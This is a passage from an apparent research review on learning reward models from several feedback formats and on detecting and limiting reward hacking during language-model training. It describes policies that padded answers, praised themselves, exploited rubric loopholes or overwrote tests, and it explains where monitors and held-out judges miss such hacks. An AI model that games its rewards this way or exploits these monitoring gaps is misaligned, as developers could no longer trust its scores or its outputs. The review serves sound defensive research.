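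A reward model's correlation with the true reward did not reliably predict how well the policy performed. Policies for a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance even though their learned rewards correlated weakly with the true reward. For a four-legged robot, the policy did much worse than the expert despite a high correlation. The researchers measured correlation on a fixed set of behaviour, but a policy's success depends on reward errors in the behaviour it produces as it changes. Combining feedback formats could therefore reduce average reward error without improving the policy.

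The simulation contained no shared human bias, such as a preference for a flashy but inefficient stride, that all six formats could inherit. All the feedback came from one true reward or from expert policies trained on it. In the tests with noisy feedback, the researchers mostly added random noise to this reward before deriving the judgments. The good result in HalfCheetah shows that averaging can work under these favourable conditions. Shared human bias can't explain the poor result in Walker2d, but weak individual formats might. The models could still share errors because all the feedback covered similar behaviour, so every model had to extrapolate when a policy did something different.

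Real people are also less predictable than these simulated judges. Their ratings and comparisons often conflict, even when they are judging the same outputs. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated a simulated robot arm's movements. They often gave different ratings to movements with similar true rewards that a simulated judge would have rated alike. Policies did slightly better with simulated ratings than with human ones.

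### Filling the gaps in each format

Training one model on everything has worked better than averaging. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combined comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and stops, in which an observer halts the policy once it has gone too far wrong. Each format has its own probability model, and all four depend on the same unknown reward. A segment with reward $R$, for instance, gets rating $k$ with probability

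$$P(k\mid R)=F(\psi_k-R)-F(\psi_{k-1}-R)$$

where $F$ is the logistic function and the $\psi_k$ are cutpoints between neighbouring ratings. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, so moving from 4 to 5 can take a larger improvement than moving from 2 to 3. They also solve the common-scale problem by translating ratings into units of the shared reward.

Calculating the probability of every possible reward function would take far too long. MAVRL uses variational inference, which searches for the best approximation within a simpler family of distributions. A neural network gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each situation or action. Training adjusts the resulting distribution $q$ to maximise

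$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim q}\Big[\sum_m \log p_m(D_m\mid R)\Big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term is high when rewards drawn from $q$ fit the feedback $D_m$ in every format $m$. The second keeps $q$ close to a neutral starting distribution $p$ unless the feedback justifies a change. The full method adds a third term that keeps the rewards consistent with the estimated long-term value of each action. Developers don't have to choose weights between formats, but they still have to weight the second and third terms, and they need a reasonable noise model for each format.

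Maps of the rewards learned on small grids show that each format left a different gap:

| Format | What it established | What it left uncertain or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Rewards along the expert's route | Most of the rest of the grid |
| Comparisons | Rewards over a wider area | Overrated squares that many routes pass through |
| Ratings | The location of the goal | The area around the goal |
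| Stops | Unsafe areas | What to do besides avoiding them |

These maps are good evidence that feedback formats can produce different errors even when they all depend on the same reward. The next table shows how combining them affected the policy. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward. In the main experiment, the combined model received all the feedback given to the four separate models. In a second experiment, every model received the same total number of judgments.

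| Task | Best single format, main experiment | All four | Best single format, equal budget | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | **100.0** | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 | **100.0** | **70.0** | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | **95.3** | **74.5** | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | **99.7** | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar lander | **115.7** | 93.5 | **115.7** | 112.4 |

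The combined model did best on all three grids in the main experiment, but it was trained on 385 judgments, while the comparison model had 64 and the demonstration model had one. With equal budgets, it didn't clearly beat the best single format in any task, probably because splitting 64 judgments among four kinds of feedback left too few of each.

Some pairs of formats did much better. With equal budgets, demonstrations and ratings together scored 99.1 on the cliff grid and 88.2 on the sparse grid, well above any single format. Demonstrations show a good route and ratings reveal the goal, so each provides information the other lacks. This pair was the best of six, but its advantage on the cliff grid is probably too large to be luck. A developer with a limited budget may gain more from two well-chosen formats than from using every available format.

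Baur and colleagues also measured reward error directly with the EPIC distance, which is zero when two reward functions differ only in ways that don't affect the best policy. In the main experiment, the combined reward was closer to the true one than any single-format reward on all three grids. With equal budgets, this held only on the trap grid, where the distance was 0.48, compared with 0.58 for the best single format. However, the policy trained on that combined reward scored 46.3, while the policy trained on comparisons alone scored 74.5.

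Averaging separately trained models did much worse than joint training. The average scored 54.9 on the cliff grid, 47.3 on the trap grid and 59.9 on the lunar lander, far below the best single format on each. On the sparse grid it scored 94.1, about the same as demonstrations alone. Baur and colleagues blame the low scores on the mismatched scales of the separate models.

Joint training also protected against some bad feedback. In one test, the simulated comparisons were almost random, but the model treated them as reliable. On the sparse grid, this lowered the score from 80 to 20 with comparisons alone, but only from 100 to 90 with all four formats. Corrupting the ratings or the stops lowered the combined model's score by at most a tenth on the cliff and sparse grids. But corrupting the demonstrations lowered it to 38 on the cliff grid and 50 on the sparse grid.

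The single demonstration in these grid experiments outweighed 384 other judgments. This is probably a case of the overestimated $\kappa$ that Ghosal and colleagues warned about, because the model assumed a very reliable demonstrator and counted every step of the route as evidence. Corrupting all four formats at once did about as much damage as corrupting the demonstration alone. But the researchers corrupted each format separately and never made all four favor the same bad route, which would be like annotators preferring long summaries in every format.

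### Tests on language models and with people

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested both ways of combining comparisons and ratings on language models. Their joint model has two output layers on one shared network, one trained on comparisons and the other on ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They compared it with averaging two separately trained models, using prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data. They used a larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, as a stand-in for the true reward.

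During reinforcement learning, the gold score rose steadily with the average of two separate models. In best-of-$n$ selection from up to 405 outputs, however, this average did worse than the comparison model alone, which the researchers attribute to the weakness of the ratings model. Joint training gave the best results in both tests, and the gold score kept rising as selection became stronger.

The joint models were also more accurate on RewardBench. The table gives results for training with 40,000 comparisons, 20,000 rated responses or both.

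| Training | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings alone | 55.8% | 66.0% |
| Comparisons alone | 64.2% | 68.5% |
| Ensemble of three comparison models | 65.2% | 69.3% |
| Joint training, comparison output only | **71.0%** | **77.8%** |

Adding ratings helped far more than adding two more comparison models. But the joint model was trained on more human labels than the ensemble, so a fairer baseline would put the same annotation effort into collecting more comparisons.

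In another experiment, they converted a set of ratings into comparisons and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each version alone and on both together. Accuracy was 50.0% with the ratings, 52.9% with the comparisons and 56.4% with both. The comparisons inherited the ratings' mistakes, so this gain can't come from formats that err in different places. Using two training losses seems to help even when the formats share mistakes, although all three results are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

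Joint training may also make the two scores less independent. In reinforcement learning, the comparison output alone worked about as well as the average of both outputs. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions, a high comparison score guarantees a minimum average rating. But the theorem concerns the model's predicted rating, not the output's true quality, so the guarantee also applies to a bad output that gets a very high comparison score. The gold model had also learned from preference data, so it could share some of the comparison model's errors and miss a hack that exploits them.

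The closest test with real annotators is still the NVIDIA study, in which training on both ratings and comparisons raised RewardBench accuracy only slightly, to 93.7%. The team then exaggerated the change that the comparisons had made to the model's parameters, which raised accuracy to 94.1%. A policy trained on this reward improved from 55.7 to 85.0 on Arena-Hard, and its answers became 27% longer. It also improved from 38.1 to 57.6 on a benchmark that corrects for length, so longer answers don't explain all of the improvement. Both of the policy's gains are measured against the policy before training, so they don't show how much the second format contributed.

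No one appears to have repeated the experiments with four or six formats on language models. The study outlined earlier, in which the same annotators use every format, could fill this gap if researchers also trained policies on the joint, averaged and single-format rewards.

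## Can disagreement between formats reveal reward hacking during training?

A feedback format held out of training can expose reward hacking that a better judge in the training format misses. In the clearest experiment, three language models preferred a trained policy's answers to those of the model it started from when they applied a rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers when they judged without it. Nobody has yet shown that this disagreement appears early enough to save a training run, and it may not appear at all if both formats reward the same fault.

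### Comparing two trends

A developer trains the policy on one feedback format and keeps a second format out of the reward. Every few dozen steps, the developer uses both formats to score the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out score levels off or falls, the developer reads some of the answers on which the formats disagree. If those answers are bad, the developer stops training or returns to an earlier checkpoint.

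Suppose that format $A$ supplies the reward, format $B$ is held out, and both use a common scale. At training step $t$, the average gap between them is

$$D_t=\mathbb{E}[\hat r_A-\hat r_B]=\mathbb{E}[e_A]-\mathbb{E}[e_B]$$

The true reward cancels, so a change in the gap means that at least one format's average error has changed. It doesn't show which:

| Change in $A$'s error | Change in $B$'s error | Change in the gap | Result |
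|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | +2 | Correct alarm |
| 0 | −2 | +2 | False alarm |
| +2 | +2 | 0 | Missed alarm |

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) used this procedure with two judges instead of two formats. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rubric reward for training on medical questions. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, scored the policy's answers to questions from a different source. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 points to 44. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

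Both judges applied the same rubrics, so comparing their verdicts could reveal a criterion that GPT-4o-mini had wrongly marked as met, but not a fault that no criterion mentioned.

### A weak and a strong rubric judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested for both problems. The team, from the AI data company Scale AI, used a rubric reward that can also include criteria for faults, which have negative weights. If $a_k=1$ means that criterion $k$ holds, the reward is

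$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,a_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-a_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

For example, a rubric might give a weight of 3 to "states the correct dose" and −1 to "is overly verbose". An answer with the correct dose then scores 4/4 if it is concise and 3/4 if it is verbose. But every weight in the team's own training data was positive.

The team trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (a small model from Alibaba), on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The paper calls these judges verifiers. All other training settings were the same.

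A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers from each checkpoint against the same rubrics. The panel never contributed to the reward. To check its reliability, the team compared its grades with earlier ones from medical and science experts, who had marked each criterion as met or unmet. The panel members agreed with the experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other.

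The team's main measure is the *exploitation rate*, which covers only the criteria that the policy has just begun to satisfy according to the training judge. Let $N_k=1$ if the judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not credit it at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Let $J_k=1$ if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

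where the sums run over all criteria of all test prompts. In the rubric for the schedule post, suppose the judge newly credits a summary with the question of how to make amends (2 points) and the intimidating boss (1 point). If the whole panel rejects the first credit, the exploitation rate for this summary is 2/3.

| Run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
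|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, almost two thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that the whole panel rejected. The rise in this share is more informative than its level, because a judge that makes random mistakes will sometimes credit a criterion that it rejected 25 steps earlier, even if the answer hasn't improved. The share would therefore be above zero even without hacking. It also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

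Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support the panel's verdict. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and kept most of that gain.

The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but both made nearly the same mix of mistakes. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was giving credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion. Both judges also inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the specific fact. Using a stronger judge with a rubric therefore reduces the number of errors but leaves the types of error mostly the same.

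### The same judges, with and without the rubric

With the strong judge in medicine, the training score and the panel's rubric score rose together. Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the final policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 medical prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

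The judges, prompts and answers were the same both times, so neither a stronger judge nor a different sample can explain the reversal. But without a rubric, the judges saw both answers and rated each from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. Their instructions also told them to mark down padding and count false claims, which rubrics rarely do. The experiment therefore changed both the format and the qualities the judges looked for. A developer who wants to find hacking may welcome both changes, but the result doesn't show that removing the rubric alone would reverse the verdict.

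| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Conciseness fell most, as answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, but factual correctness and relevance also fell by about a point each. All three judges rated the trained policy lower overall.

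The contents of the rubrics suggest why. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as the statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. They gave only 8.6% to criteria about avoiding faults, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements". Listing facts that a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way in which an answer could be wrong, bloated or off the point.

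Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, 18 for content and 2 for avoiding faults. If a policy adds several paragraphs that meet four more content criteria, it gains 20 points out of 100. If those paragraphs also make it fail both fault criteria, it loses 10, so training still favours the longer answer.

The trained policy's scores fit this account. The share of content criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria it met rose from 26% to 60%. Across checkpoints, answers that met more content criteria also contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. These are correlations, and nobody has yet retrained the policy with more weight on faults to see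 whether the problem disappears.

A repeat on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is for avoiding faults, gave a smaller split. The panel preferred the trained policy on 68% of prompts with the rubric and the starting model on 57% without it, counting only prompts where a majority of the panel picked a winner in both formats. The explanation predicts this smaller split, although HealthBench also differs from the training rubrics in other ways.

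A fixed rubric also gives the policy a stable target. Yang and colleagues removed a random selection of criteria from the reward at each step, so that a template written to satisfy one criterion would not always be rewarded. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score that the stronger judge gave on science questions late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. But removing criteria can't add a penalty for a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

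The Scale AI study had only one training run per setting, so the results don't show how much they would vary with a different random seed. Language models supplied all the reference judgments on the trained policies. The experts had checked how well the panel applied individual criteria to answers from older models, but not whether its rubric-free preferences were right. The team scored the checkpoints to study hacking and did not use the scores to stop or change a run, so we don't know whether acting on the disagreement would have produced a better policy.

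### False alarms

Ratings and comparisons can disagree on most pairs before any training, as GPT-3.5-Turbo's did on 58% of pairs in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. A high conflict rate is therefore not a sign of hacking, and a developer has to look for a rise from the starting level. With 300 prompts, the sampling error of a 58% rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58\times0.42}{300}}\approx0.028$$

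or about 2.8 points. A later checkpoint has a similar error, so the difference between the two has an error of about $2.8\sqrt2\approx4$ points. By the usual standard of 1.96 standard errors, the conflict rate would have to rise by about 8 points, to 66%, before the developer could rule out chance. Using the same prompts each time should reduce the error somewhat, and using four times as many halves it.

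Another problem is that repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. An 8-point threshold gives a false alarm at about 2.5% of checkpoints, so 20 independent checks have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Raising the threshold to about 11 points reduces that chance to roughly 5%, but the developer will notice hacking later.

Counting only the pairs on which the formats pick opposite winners should make the alarm more sensitive. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, these were 8.9% of all pairs. Which answer the training format favours in these conflicts also matters. If both formats compare each checkpoint with the starting model, the training format should favour the checkpoint's answer in about half of the conflicts at step zero, when the two models are identical. At that rate of conflict, 300 prompts would produce about 27 conflicts, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 7 would happen by chance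 about 2% of the time.

The Scale AI results pass this test easily. In the main medical comparison, the panel's majority picked a winner in both formats on 432 prompts. On 304 of them, it favoured the trained policy with the rubric and the starting model without it. The reverse happened on only 8, an imbalance too large for noise to explain.

A constant bias in either format can't cause a false alarm if the developer looks only at changes. Yang and colleagues argue that constant strictness in either of their two judges would lower that judge's whole curve by the same amount but couldn't make it bend downward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise recommends subtracting the starting model's gap from the trained policy's gap, to separate earlier miscalibration from what training added. It also recommends reporting the two scores separately, because the gap depends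 on the scale of each.

Reporting each format's score separately also helps to identify harmless gaps. In Gao and colleagues' simple case with equal variances, only half of the gain in the training score is real. A held-out format whose errors are unrelated to the training format's would rise half as fast as the training score, so the gap between them would widen even while the policy was improving. A falling held-out score is therefore much stronger evidence of harm than a widening gap.

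Even a falling held-out score can be a false alarm, because the held-out format's error may change as the policy changes. Suppose a policy learns to give doctors longer and more detailed answers, which they find useful. A judge told to penalize padding could score these answers lower. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't rule out such errors, so they also looked at which criteria GPT-4o-mini had overcredited. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which supports the stronger judge's scores. Careful human judgments of a few dozen disputed answers would be a more direct check.

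### Missed alarms

If both formats reward the same fault, their scores rise together and the gap between them does not reveal the hacking. For example, two signals each overrated the padded summary of the schedule post by 4 points. The risk depends on the training format's weaknesses, so a held-out format that exposes one hack may miss another.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) induced reward hacking by planting biases in a rubric judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Because they also recorded the score without the bonus, they could tell when the policy began to exploit the bonus. They then tested the policies on benchmarks not used in training, including Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers.

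| Policy, trained to follow instructions | IFBench (checkable instructions) | Arena-Hard (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The policy that had learned to praise itself followed instructions much less well, but its score on Arena-Hard, which uses pairwise comparisons, was slightly higher than before training. A developer who held out pairwise comparisons as the check would have missed the problem, but could have found it with a program that tests whether instructions are followed. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also favors self-praise, which would fit the earlier finding that an assertive tone sways comparisons more than ratings. Comparisons can still reveal this hack in some cases. When the same team trained a policy on medical questions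 with the same bonus, its Arena-Hard score fell from 10.3 to 8.5.

Held-out tests of the same kind as the training tests can also miss reward hacking. In three cases in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, the coding agent Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both the visible and the held-out tests because the problem's test cases were too poorly distributed to expose the flaw. More held-out tests from the same distribution would probably have missed it too.

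A rising average held-out score can also hide answers that got worse. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer questions about images or refuse them as unsafe. The held-out scores came from a larger model that never supplied the reward in these experiments. When the reward checked answers against reference keywords, a 32-billion-parameter policy's average score rose by 0.22 points on a 10-point scale, but 26.4% of its answers were worse than before training.

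To find such cases, Yao and colleagues take only the outputs whose training reward has risen above that of the model before reinforcement learning, and calculate the share that the held-out judge classifies as hacking. This share, which they call the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate, applies the idea of the exploitation rate to whole outputs instead of single criteria. If it exceeds the hacking rate among all outputs, the reward gains are concentrated on bad outputs. This happened in several settings, including the smallest policy trained with a reward for structure and refusals, where 42.6% of all outputs were hacks. The researchers recommend watching this rate during training, but they don't report how early it would give a warning.

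Measuring how similarly two formats rank a policy's outputs won't solve the problem either, because the rank correlation between Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models fell even though all of them still rewarded the hack.

### Signals that need no second format

Some detectors look inside the policy or the reward model instead of asking another judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the *self-internalization gap*, which measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it would write with the rubric in front of it. At each checkpoint, the policy sees the rubric $C$ and writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds each answer with and without the rubric:

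$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\big],\qquad y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer averages −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being given the rubric. If the policy instead learns tricks that fool the judge, the gap should stop closing.

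Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training score kept rising almost to the end. In the medical runs with that judge, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost almost none of the panel's score, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training score would have lost up to 1.8 points. The method needs no outside judge, but a developer can recognise a peak only after it has passed.

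The self-internalization gap can't detect a fault in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, which would have looked like steady progress to a developer, but the rubric-free judges preferred the starting model. Only a judgment outside the rubric revealed the problem, and this is the best argument so far for holding out a different format as well as a different judge.

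*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on a reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which it calculates its score. A "hacker" policy first learns to find high-scoring outputs that evade the detector, while the detector learns to distinguish these from good outputs. One test used 500 genuine responses and 500 hacks that the reward model scored almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89. The detector gave the genuine responses an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine, against 0.21 for the hacks. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave 0.78 and 0.34. The reward model's activations evidently contain information that its final score leaves out.

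Among high-scoring responses, the detector wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of the genuine ones and missed 5% to 9% of the hacks, depending on the type of hack. Even these rates produce many false alarms while hacking is rare. Take the figures for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong: 6.8% false alarms and 8.6% misses. If 1% of outputs are hacks, then

$$\frac{0.01\times0.914}{0.01\times0.914+0.99\times0.068}\approx12\%$$

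of the flagged outputs really are hacks. If 30% of outputs are hacks, the figure is 85%. Individual flags are therefore weak evidence early in training, though a rise in the share of flagged outputs, from about 8% to 32% in this example, would be easy to notice.

In another test, the researchers report an average AUC of 0.82. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random genuine response above a random hack, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That test must have used harder examples, because error rates as low as those above imply an AUC of at least 0.85. The detector also worked less well on kinds of hacking it had not seen. Detectors trained on sycophancy recognised excessive length with an AUC of about 0.75, and detectors trained on excessive length recognised sycophancy about as well. When detectors were trained on cheating in code and tested on another kind of hacking, or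 the other way round, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62.

Beigi and colleagues warn that a detector of this kind may miss failures caused by flaws in the preference data. If labelers prefer padded answers, the detector, like the reward model, learns to treat padding as genuine quality. A rubric or fact check might still expose the padding, so a held-out format and an internal detector could complement each other.

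Detectors can also become outdated as the policy changes. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports that monitors of a policy's internal activations still flagged nearly all of 278 hacking responses after training that used the monitors in the reward. They raised few false alarms on 275 other responses. But the researchers supplied the same responses before and after training, so the test doesn't show whether the monitors would detect new hacks.

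The best evidence of early warning comes from questioning the policy. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs against tests with three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy a fixed set of programs that passed the tests without solving the task. They asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how the program got past them. The warning score is the share of programs for which the policy answered all three questions well. It reached 35% at about step 124, and sustained hacking (at least 25% of outputs) began at about step 164.

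A lead of 40 steps could give a developer time to act if they check often. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with the highest warning scores were also more likely to hack soon afterwards, reaching an average hacking rate of 37% within 20 steps. But the researchers call the 35% threshold descriptive, so a developer would first need to set a threshold on other runs.

The warning score can stay high after a policy has mostly stopped hacking, because it measures what the policy has learned rather than its current behaviour. When the researchers switched a hacking policy to a complete set of tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the score stayed at about 73%. The warning still had some basis, since hacking became common again within 22 steps when the old tests returned, compared with 164 the first time. These results cover only programming, where the policy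 has definite loopholes to describe. A gradual drift towards longer answers might not produce a similar warning.

Another approach is to search the training records for changes in style. Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave a language-model agent the prompts, outputs, scores and rubrics from six runs with planted biases, without telling it what the biases were. The best version dated the start of hacking to within 16 steps in five runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth, where the bias was towards a particular layout. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Comparing early outputs with late ones seems to matter because a self-praising answer looks harmless until it is seen as part of a trend across thousands. But the agent could see outputs from after the hacking had started, so these results measure how accurately it dates a hack, not how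 early it could warn of one. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because all six runs contained hacking.

A developer can also estimate the risk before training begins. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a simulator that tracks how the chances of correct, hacking and other outputs change for each prompt. After being fitted to ten training runs of a small model, it predicted when at least half of a larger model's outputs would be hacks. The median error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same training setup. Predicted and actual times had a rank correlation of 0.85 across setups. The start of hacking varied between repeated runs, so a warning time taken from one earlier run is unreliable. A policy that hacked more before training also did not always become dominated by hacking sooner.

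A developer could use such predictions to decide when to score checkpoints more often, which would make an expensive held-out format affordable. But the simulator learns from outputs that a program has already labelled as hacks, namely attempts to overwrite tests or hard-code answers. It can't predict a fault that nobody has defined, and it has been tested only on code. No comparable method has yet shown how many training steps of warning a developer would get for open-ended writing and advice.

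## What happens when training penalises disagreement?

A developer can subtract disagreement between signals from the reward instead of only monitoring it. Training then stops favouring outputs that a single signal overrates. But outputs that every signal overrates keep their full reward and can become the highest-scoring ones left. The penalty also makes disagreement nearly useless as a warning, because the policy learns to avoid outputs on which the signals disagree. Correcting the remaining errors requires trusted labels from outside the reward, though perhaps not many.

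### Two cautious rewards

The simplest way to combine $k$ signals on a common scale is to train on their mean, $\bar r$. A *worst-case* objective uses the lowest score instead, and a *variance-penalised* objective subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance across signals:

$$\hat r_{\min}=\min_j \hat r_j,\qquad \hat r_{\mathrm{var}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\hat r_j-\bar r)^2$$

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested both rules on ensembles of reward models in a single format. Following the design of Gao and colleagues, they used a larger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the truth. This model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions, and in some experiments the team reversed a random quarter of its labels to simulate disagreement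 among people. They then trained five small reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed.

In best-of-$n$ selection from up to 12,500 responses, the gold score never fell under either cautious rule, but it did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, preventing the fall took a penalty of 0.2, and the policy ended up noticeably worse.

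This design favoured ensembles. Random label reversals aren't tied to any particular kind of output, so they don't teach all five models the same bias. Any bias in the gold model also counted as true reward. Eisenstein and colleagues looked at the outputs themselves and found hacks that every ensemble member rewarded.

Later tests have given mixed results. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, a 2024 paper on summarisation, training on the mean of a deliberately diverse ensemble still led to overoptimisation. A variance penalty eliminated it, again as measured by a gold reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons. Each policy trained this way implies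 a reward, and the rule takes the lowest of these across several policies.

Afrin and Shihab replaced the gold model with exact answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Five reward models from several families scored 32 candidate solutions to each of 120 test problems. The lowest-score rule and the variance penalty each selected a correct solution on 10.8% of the problems, one problem more than the plain mean, which did so on 10.0%. The best single model reached 7.5%. The model that wrote the solutions was very weak, and most problems had no correct candidate, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, it gives no reason to expect cautious rules to do much better than averaging.

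### Removing one hack and leaving another

Invented scores for three summaries of the schedule post show what a penalty for disagreement can and can't do. The comparison model, which has no upper limit on its scores, greatly overrates the fluent summary. All three formats overrate the padded one.

| Summary | True reward | Comparison | Rating | Critique | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
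| Faithful and complete | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.9 |
| Fluent, wrong week | 3 | 15 | 3 | 3 | **7** | 3 | 3.8 |
| Padded with copied sentences | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | **5** | **5.9** |

The mean selects the wrong-week summary. Both cautious rules move it to last place, as intended, but they then select the padded summary, which is even worse. No value of $\lambda$ puts the faithful summary ahead of the padded one, because the disagreement between formats is the same for both.

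The reason is visible in the earlier split of each signal's error into a shared part $b$ and a separate part $u_j$. Writing $\bar u$ for the mean of the separate parts gives

$$\hat r_{\min}=r^*+b+\min_j u_j,\qquad \hat r_{\mathrm{var}}=r^*+b+\bar u-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The shared error $b$ enters both rewards in full. A stronger penalty changes only how the separate errors count, so it makes a shared error more attractive relative to the alternatives.

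The choice between the two rules depends on how the signals' errors are distributed. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both from a single formula. They treat the scores as guesses about the true reward and imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the lower guesses at a cost set by $\beta$. The resulting reward is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{-\hat r_j/\beta}\Big)$$

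This is close to the mean when $\beta$ is large and close to the lowest score when $\beta$ is small. The variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ approximates it, and the two are equal when the guesses follow a normal distribution.

Scores from different formats can be far from normally distributed. For the wrong-week summary with $\beta=1$, the full formula gives 3.4, while the variance penalty gives $7-0.5\times32=-9$, although no format scored the summary below 3. Variance is also hard to estimate from so few signals. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71% of the true variance for five signals, and the same calculation gives 100% for three. A developer with three or four formats, one of which can be very wrong, is probably better off using the full formula or the lowest score. The paper has no experiments that test this.

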